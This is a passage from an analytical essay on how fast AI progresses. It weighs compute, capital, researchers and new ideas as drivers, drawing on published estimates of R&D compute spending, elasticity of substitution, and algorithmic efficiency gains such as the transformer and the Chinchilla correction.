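| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, some 60 years in research |
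| Hype | No figure, but often very quick | AI agents, suddenly all over San Francisco's bus advertisements |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of continuous deployment | Electrification of homes |

Brooks also describes a "gold rush" after the first solid demonstration of an idea, when major variations on it appear about every six months. That fits the quick adoption of component techniques in language models.

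His figure for software is less convincing. Linux was running a large share of the world's web servers long before 2012, so the date a rival company embraced it is an odd measure of mass adoption. Chatbots have also spread much faster than his rule predicts. More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT came out. Most already had a phone or computer, so they didn't have to buy new equipment or wait for a factory to make it.

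*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from invention to effect into four steps. Developers build a model, developers turn it into useful products, users learn what the products are good for, and organizations and laws change. Each step has its own speed limit, and a more capable model does little to raise the last two. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the costs of failing to modernize it are enormous. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan estimated that AI's transformative effects would take decades to unfold.

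In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. A count of users is therefore weak evidence against their view. It helps to distinguish between access to AI, regular use and changes in how people work.

Access has grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have expected. They noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently only 200 million a year later, and took this as a sign that most curious early users had already tried it. AI products as a whole now have more than a billion users. That count isn't strictly comparable with ChatGPT's, but growth on that scale suggests that the slowdown didn't last.

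Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence on regular use concerns "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering these models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. But the two report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. Much of the delay thus came from a confusing product, which OpenAI could fix with one release, rather than from slow-changing habits.

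Firms show a similar gap. According to Stanford figures quoted in Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), 88% of organizations use AI, but few of them use agents yet. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but agents that can finish long tasks are so new that few organizations would use them yet even if they were spreading fast. If few still use them in 2028, that would be much stronger evidence for slow diffusion.

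Changed work is the hardest of the three to measure. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, though today's models are far better than the ones those doctors had. Radiology offers a longer record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect magazine reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

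## What do more compute, capital and researchers each speed up?

Extra chips and money can speed up a laboratory's work of turning a published idea into a finished model. That work consists largely of experiments, which use far more of a lab's research budget than training the models it releases. Chips and money do little to speed up later steps, such as a hospital reorganizing its radiology department.

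### Compute and experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of this went to the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data (model-written training text), basic research and unreleased models. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spreads some of its costs over several years. But the error would have to be very large for final runs to account for most of the spending.

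Denain and Wu found the same at two Chinese companies that spent less than a twentieth as much, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Final runs made up about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

With many chips, a lab can test ten ideas in the same week instead of one after another. It can try the best one in a larger model soon afterward and put it into the next frontier run if it still works.

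Inventing a technique usually takes much less compute than training a large model. Barnett added up the operations behind the experiments in the original papers for the 36 techniques in his catalogue. The 2017 transformer paper used about 4×10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. Training Grok 4 took about twelve million times as many. About half of the techniques needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half needed hardware no faster than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, while GPT-4.5 probably trained on at least 40,000 of them.

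But compute requirements are rising quickly. Among techniques that needed significant computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Barnett estimates that chip performance per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each technique as well as buying better chips. If the trends continue, the median technique of 2028 will need about 10^24 operations and a thousand H100s.

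Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no computation, but several of these still required a lot of hardware. Someone who invents a way to split a model across hundreds of chips needs hundreds of chips to test it, though only briefly. One such method used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. He left out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and much of the later testing of techniques in large models. That testing can take more compute than the invention. OpenAI's experiments with fill-in-middle training took about 6.6×10^22 operations, and DeepSeek's check two years later took 8.6×10^22. On the other hand, researchers at well-equipped labs had little reason to save compute, and might have managed with less if they had to.

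A shortage of compute therefore rarely stops people from trying an idea of this kind on a small scale. It is a much bigger obstacle to testing whether the idea works in a frontier model, and that testing is part of development time.

### Money, people and shared tools

Much of a lab's capital buys compute. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and the infrastructure around it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers.

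Capital can also pay for data. If Wissner-Gross's count is right, a lack of data often delayed the use of algorithms that already existed. Outsiders know little about how much labs now spend on data.

A company with a large budget can also better afford a failed experiment. One costing $50 million would have used 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget in 2024, but more than a third of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year. MiniMax would have good reason to wait for somebody else to try the idea first, but if everyone waits, the idea is delayed.

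Extra researchers let a lab pursue more ideas at once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the staffs of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. AI publications took eleven years to grow that much, so the frontier labs expanded far faster than the field. (The staff figures include salespeople and managers as well as researchers.)

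Doubling the number of researchers may not double the speed of research, because some will duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Economists often represent this by making the rate of progress proportional to effort^λ. If λ were 0.5, a lab would need four times the effort to go twice as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for frontier AI research.

Shared tools save time even for people with small budgets. Meta's engineers worked out how to split a model's weights across many chips and built the method into PyTorch, a free software library, so other teams didn't have to write their own. Open weights also spare researchers the training run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

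Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) benefited from this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. To learn how training compute affects the length of the tasks a model can complete, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which three researchers could hardly have trained themselves.

But these savings mostly apply to ideas that build on existing models. Researchers developing a replacement for the transformer can't start from a transformer's weights, so shared tools would probably save them less time.

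### Steps that stay slow

Training a large model takes months even at the richest labs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run took between 90 and 165 days. Training steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced. More chips let the model process more text per step, but beyond a certain point the extra text adds little. Labs have also tended to use extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner.

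An AI company can be short of time even when it has plenty of money. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI thinks the company trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because a larger run would have taken longer and competitors were close behind.

Experiments also have to run in sequence when the result of one determines the design of the next. Even a lab that can run a hundred versions of an experiment at once has to wait for the results before it can design the follow-up.

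Then someone has to judge which results matter. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and a lab can't afford to test every promising change at full scale. That may be why RMSNorm and SwiGLU spread slowly although they were cheap to try. Cunningham and colleagues count new architectures among the improvements that are expensive to verify, unlike, for example, speeding up an existing model.

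In an invented example, an idea takes 24 months to develop. More resources can speed up 16 months of that work, but not the other eight.

| Step | Before (months) | With tenfold speed where possible (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 5 | 0.5 |
| Independent experiments | 6 | 0.6 |
| Collecting data | 3 | 0.3 |
| Obtaining and setting up chips | 2 | 0.2 |
| Experiments that depend on earlier results | 3 | 3 |
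| Final training run | 3 | 3 |
| Judging the results | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **9.6** |

If s is the speedup on the first four steps, the total time in months is

T = 8 + 16/s.

A tenfold speedup makes the whole project only 2.5 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would cut the total to about 8.2 months, and no amount of resources would get it below eight. After a tenfold speedup, the lab would save more time by cutting two months from the slow steps than by making all the other steps instant.

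Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used similar reasoning about programming at Anthropic. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, a team that used to spend half its time coding could at most double its output, however fast coding becomes.

The eight slow months could be shortened. For example, a better way to predict how large models will behave from small ones could reduce the time spent judging. But that would take a new idea about how to do research, which the lab might have to wait for.

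### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Labs can sometimes use one resource in place of another. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or test ideas in tiny models, while researchers with chips to spare can just try everything. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ:

σ = (% change in K/L) / (% change in w/r)

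Here K is the compute used for research, L is researchers' labor, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, compute per researcher doesn't change and σ is 0. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

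A standard formula for the combined research effort, F, is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight given to compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to F when a lab hires more researchers but gets no more compute. It assumes equal weights and equal starting amounts, K = L = 1.

| σ | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
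|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

A fixed supply of compute caps what any number of researchers can achieve if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips, but the estimate is also relevant to hiring human researchers.

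Two versions of the model gave opposite results. With researchers and raw compute as the inputs, σ is 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace compute. With researchers and near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the largest models, σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

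The two versions lead to different interpretations of the same history. Over the decade, the price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages while labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, so they were probably using compute in place of something else. But frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If labs devoted more of their budgets to compute despite that increase, they probably had no good alternative.

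The choice between them depends on whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as frontier models do. Barnett's figures suggest that experiments do have to grow, but more slowly. The number of computing operations used to develop a new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold. However, this comparison leaves out most large-scale checks, which are the experiments that have to be close to the size of frontier models.

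The data are also too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at all four companies. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, which leaves very little evidence for the second estimate. Epoch AI's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

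The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. A different method of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which makes compute and labor weak complements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to their research teams and compare the results. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes letting the public see how labs divide their compute. That would at least replace the guess about research compute with real numbers.

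In the meantime, some forecasters use a middle value of σ. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is 1. In this model, ten times the labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as fast, and ten times both makes it ten times as fast.

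Tadepalli used this model to dispute METR's estimate that AI systems account for 80% of a recent speedup in Anthropic's research. He found that their share drops below half if one allows for growth in R&D compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. Both claims about compute could be right, since experiments can get more compute without final training runs growing any faster.

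### What a fall in investment would change

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. When share prices fall, labs keep the chips they have, and free software and open weights remain available to everyone, but new data centers become harder to finance.

Some labs could keep operating for a while without new investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion of it. Even without any revenue, that would pay for about three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. It would not pay for much growth, because if Anthropic's spending quadrupled again, one year would cost about $160 billion, more than it holds. The company has also already committed roughly $800 billion to compute. A long shortage of capital would therefore be more likely to stop the growth in compute than to reduce the compute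 labs already use.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, improvement in algorithms depends only on experiment compute, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

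They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI reaches month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for AI that completes such tasks 80% of the time.

These delays are probably too long if researchers can make up for some of the missing compute, because the main model leaves researchers out. The delays could be about right if a fall in investment also led labs to stop hiring, since growth in both researchers and compute would then slow.

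Labs with less money would probably give up risky large experiments before they gave up the next product. Unproven ideas would then be tested at frontier scale later, which would lengthen their development time. The effect on waiting time is harder to predict. Barnett suggests that researchers with scarce compute would run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and perhaps turn to ideas that need less compute. Many of them could still get eight H100s, which would have been enough for about half of the techniques in his catalogue.

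## How much recent AI progress came from new ideas?

Barnett's catalogue lists the dates of 36 techniques and the compute it took to invent them, but not how much they improved the models that used them. Most of AI's recent progress may have come from hundreds of small ideas like these, from bigger training runs, or from a few large ideas such as the transformer.

### Measuring an idea in units of compute

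Researchers usually express the value of a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the technique's benefit. If the old method needs 10^22 operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 2×10^21, the gain is five. The gain can vary with the amount of compute the old method uses. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this factor over the years. Most estimates of it also include better training data, which reduces the compute a model needs, so the term "algorithmic" is a little misleading.

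The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. They concluded that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months. But later models used both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell from historical records which of the two helped. The statistical model also assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI by one of the same researchers, calls this assumption clearly false and concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

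### Testing the techniques directly

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, which involve removing one component of a model, or replacing it with its predecessor, and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. They varied five components of a small transformer and its training: the optimizer, the normalization, the encoding of word positions, the activation function (which transforms the signals inside each layer) and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.

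Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the schedules made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the team got only 7.9-fold when they made all the changes together. Techniques evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will give too high a total.

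The team took rough values for three other improvements from the literature: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was then

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76,

which is about 290 times too small to explain 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

Their explanation for most of the gap is that some ideas are worth more in larger training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language networks before 2017, at a range of sizes. In both designs, the error in predicting text falls along a power law as compute grows:

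LSTM error = 1.9 + aC^(−α)

Transformer error = 1.9 + bC^(−β)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponents α and β set how fast the rest of the error falls. Setting the two errors equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM trained with C operations:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the transformer's error falls faster, so that β is larger than α, the gain grows as compute increases.

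The experiments supported the second case. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. By contrast, undoing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent, so they seem to be worth about as much in a small model as in a large one. Three of them, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings, took about two years or more to reach frontier models.

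A second idea gained value with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model bigger, with a smaller increase in training text. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results within the range Kaplan's team tested, so the mistake wasted much compute only in larger runs.

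Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains at the compute level of 2023, which they put at 1.3×10^22 operations for a notable model, though the largest runs used far more. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, so we can use logarithms to calculate each idea's share of the total.

| Improvement | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
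| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Other improvements counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two ideas thus account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The small improvements make up only 12%, but their combined 2.6-fold gain still cuts the compute for a training run by more than 60%. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many untested techniques with small effects might explain the difference.

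People with little compute gained much less from these advances. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) gives over a decade.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose developers adopt one mixture-of-experts design and then only train it with more compute each year. Its efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so algorithmic progress by that measure is zero. But the same models appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. A steady rise in measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence of a steady supply of new ideas.

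### The risk of extrapolating from tiny models

No one has trained an LSTM with close to the compute of a 2023 model. The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, while DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating the trend to another 100,000 times as much compute.

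A small error in the exponent becomes a large error over that range of compute. If an advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it grows 32-fold over five powers of ten. With an exponent 25% smaller it grows only 13-fold, and with one 25% larger, 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by this much, and the two large ideas still made up most of the total, so the ranking is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

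The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, an old optimizer. People long thought SGD was inherently bad for transformers, but it comes close to newer optimizers when researchers choose its settings carefully. On the other hand, the measured transformer exponent (0.093) agrees well with an earlier study that used similar data, and the transformer's gain at the 2017 scale is not far from the 60-fold that Ho's team estimated from historical models. The transformer seems to have been by far the biggest improvement of the period, though the exact size of its gain at the frontier is much less certain.

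### The case for compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026), MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson attributed recent AI progress more to compute than to new ideas. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated how much the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on training compute, release date and developer. They used release date to capture progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect to capture a company's own methods, or "secret sauce".

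By one estimate, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Over the period studied, the actual compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while shared ideas multiplied effective compute by 7.5. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(y/(1−y)) for a score of y, by 0.79. Multiplying 0.79 by the base-10 logarithm of each growth factor gives 0.79 × 3.7 ≈ 2.9 for actual compute and 0.79 × 0.875 ≈ 0.7 for shared ideas, so compute contributed about four times as much.

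That result depends heavily on the 5,000-fold figure, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, a 5,000-fold increase would take more than five years, but the data cover only two and a half. The best model in the study's data for the first period is a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the much stronger GPT-4 came out in the same period. The data thus seem to start well behind the frontier and end near it, at GPT-4.5, which makes compute growth look faster than it was.

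Shared progress, however, was substantial. The 7.5-fold gain took about nineteen months, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, which is about 3.5-fold a year. Compute grew fivefold a year, so it accounts for 56% of the combined logarithmic growth and shared methods account for 44%. This rough calculation leaves out the developers' own methods, but it gives a fairly even split instead of a lopsided one.

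Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a similar split by another route. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, whose members share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

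Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year in total, so better methods and data accounted for a little over half of the growth. But the estimates are very uncertain. The estimated improvement is fourfold a year based on the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold based on Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that gains are the same at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test.

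### The case for ideas

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that in many cases the number was far lower, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Grok 4, an older and weaker model, used about 5×10^26 in 2025, so some of the best models of 2026 needed less than a fifth as much compute.

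Kaplan also compared several models' pretraining loss (their error in predicting text before any later training) with their capability scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
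| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretraining run, scored only ten points higher than GPT-4o. It also represents the frontier at the end of the "secret sauce" data, where its score counts as evidence for the role of compute.

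Unlike outside researchers, Kaplan can see Anthropic's records, but his totals cover only final training runs, which account for a small part of a lab's R&D compute. A small model can learn from text that a larger one generated, and the compute used to train the larger one isn't counted in the small model's total. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If some Claude models learned from larger internal ones, their low totals make the contribution of new ideas look larger than it was. Kaplan himself still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

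### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates cover different years, measure success differently and don't agree on what counts as an idea.

| Estimate | Period | Measure of success | What counts besides compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | All methods and data | 22,000-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | Mainly network design and model size | 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale |
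| Mertens and colleagues | Oct 2022–Mar 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Shared progress, with company methods separate | 7.5-fold; compute dominates |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to late 2025 | 38 benchmarks | All methods and data, without distilled models | About sixfold a year |
| Kaplan | "Recent years", up to late 2026 | Loss and capability scores | All methods, including reinforcement learning | Algorithms dominate |

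Kaplan and Mertens and colleagues disagree largely because they cover different periods. The data from Mertens and colleagues stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were about six months old. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best capability score nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of these models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning may bring the same gain as ten times the pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run.

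OpenAI's figures also show that the source of progress changed over time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

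Pretraining then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own code, so part of the speedup may be an artifact. The loss alone also doesn't show whether a lab found better methods, found better data or simply used more chips.

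The answer can depend on how success is measured, even for the same years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute later developers needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. However, a model that wasted compute is easier to catch up with, and one reader commented that models such as Grok 3 inflate the figure because their developers probably made up for weak methods with large amounts of compute.

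The third difference, over what counts as an idea, is the hardest to resolve. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides the progress into core algorithms, methods for handling long texts, optimizations, better data and new training methods. The share of progress that came from new ideas can vary greatly depending on which of these categories count as ideas.

Optimizations are one kind of work that the usual measures miss. Engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training runs use more of them. If a company used 40% of its chips' peak speed last year and 40% this year in a much larger run, an outsider would record a lot of compute growth and no algorithmic progress. But the company could not have used the extra compute without the engineers' work.

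Most estimates count better data as algorithmic progress, though much of the improvement comes from careful filtering rather than new insight. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

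Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They also suspect that data quality matters less in large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

Some of the efficiency has no known cause. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a commonsense test with about a tenth of their compute. Gopher's paper describes nothing that obviously explains the difference. Mertens and colleagues also found that some models used their compute about 40 times as efficiently as others by the same developer. Skilled execution, which rivals can't copy from a paper, may explain part of this.

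Gains from new training methods are the hardest to express as a multiple of compute. A reader of the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. That comparison works for easy tasks, but for advanced mathematics it isn't clear that any amount of extra pretraining would have brought GPT-3 to the level of a reasoning model. If no amount would have, the gain can't be expressed as a finite multiple of compute. Studies that leave out such methods will underestimate how much progress came from new ideas.

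### Many small ideas or a few large ones?

After these corrections, better methods and data seem to account for about half of the frontier's growth from 2023 to 2025, and probably more in 2026. That share could come from many modest improvements or a few major ones, and the two cases have different implications for waiting and development time.

If progress comes mainly from many small ideas, a lab with more researchers and chips can expect fairly steady gains, because it doesn't have to wait for any particular idea when another will work about as well. Rapid adoption would then also be good evidence about future progress. The data improvements fit this description, since researchers can try a new filter, train a model on the filtered data and see whether it helps.

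If a few large ideas matter most, the field may keep progressing for years by using one of them. Compute made the transformer more valuable long after 2017, without anyone having to invent a successor. Reasoning by reinforcement learning may be another example. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that progress sped up about twofold at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The two companies may have benefited from the same idea at different times. If so, a forecaster who expected a third acceleration after seeing these two would be counting one idea twice.

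The evidence suggests that progress in network design came mostly from a few large ideas, while progress in data came from many small improvements. A new paradigm would be more like an advance in network design, where one jump since 2012 was far bigger than the rest. With only one such case, we can infer almost nothing about how long the next will take.

Compute can also help people recognize a major idea. A team with a modest budget could have seen that the transformer was good, because it was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparisons. But the rule that Chinchilla corrected looked fine until someone tested it in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A lab short of chips would discard such a method, and the idea would sit unused. More compute could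 shorten that delay, which is part of development time.

To show how much their newest ideas depend on more compute, labs could train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute, then compare it with last year's model. Davidson (2026) suggests this test in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a company's new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient in a larger run and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. If the real figures are that close, a slowdown in compute would remove only a small part of each year's gains from new methods. A much wider gap would mean that the labs' recent ideas depend on ever larger training runs for most of their value, as the transformer does.

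## Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?

AI methods become several times more efficient every year, but the number of people and chips used to improve them is also rising quickly. If each improvement takes more research than the last, companies need more people and chips just to keep improving at the same pace, and a bigger budget shortens the wait for the next idea less than expected. Economists have looked for this pattern in older industries, which have much longer records.

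### Research productivity in other fields

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology, or of a whole economy, into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Suppose 100 researchers once raised corn yields by 2% a year, and it now takes 200 researchers to do the same. Research productivity would have halved, even though yields grow as fast as before.

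The four economists calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. A company that spends $10 million on research when these men earn $100,000 on average has 100 effective researchers, even if much of the money pays for equipment.

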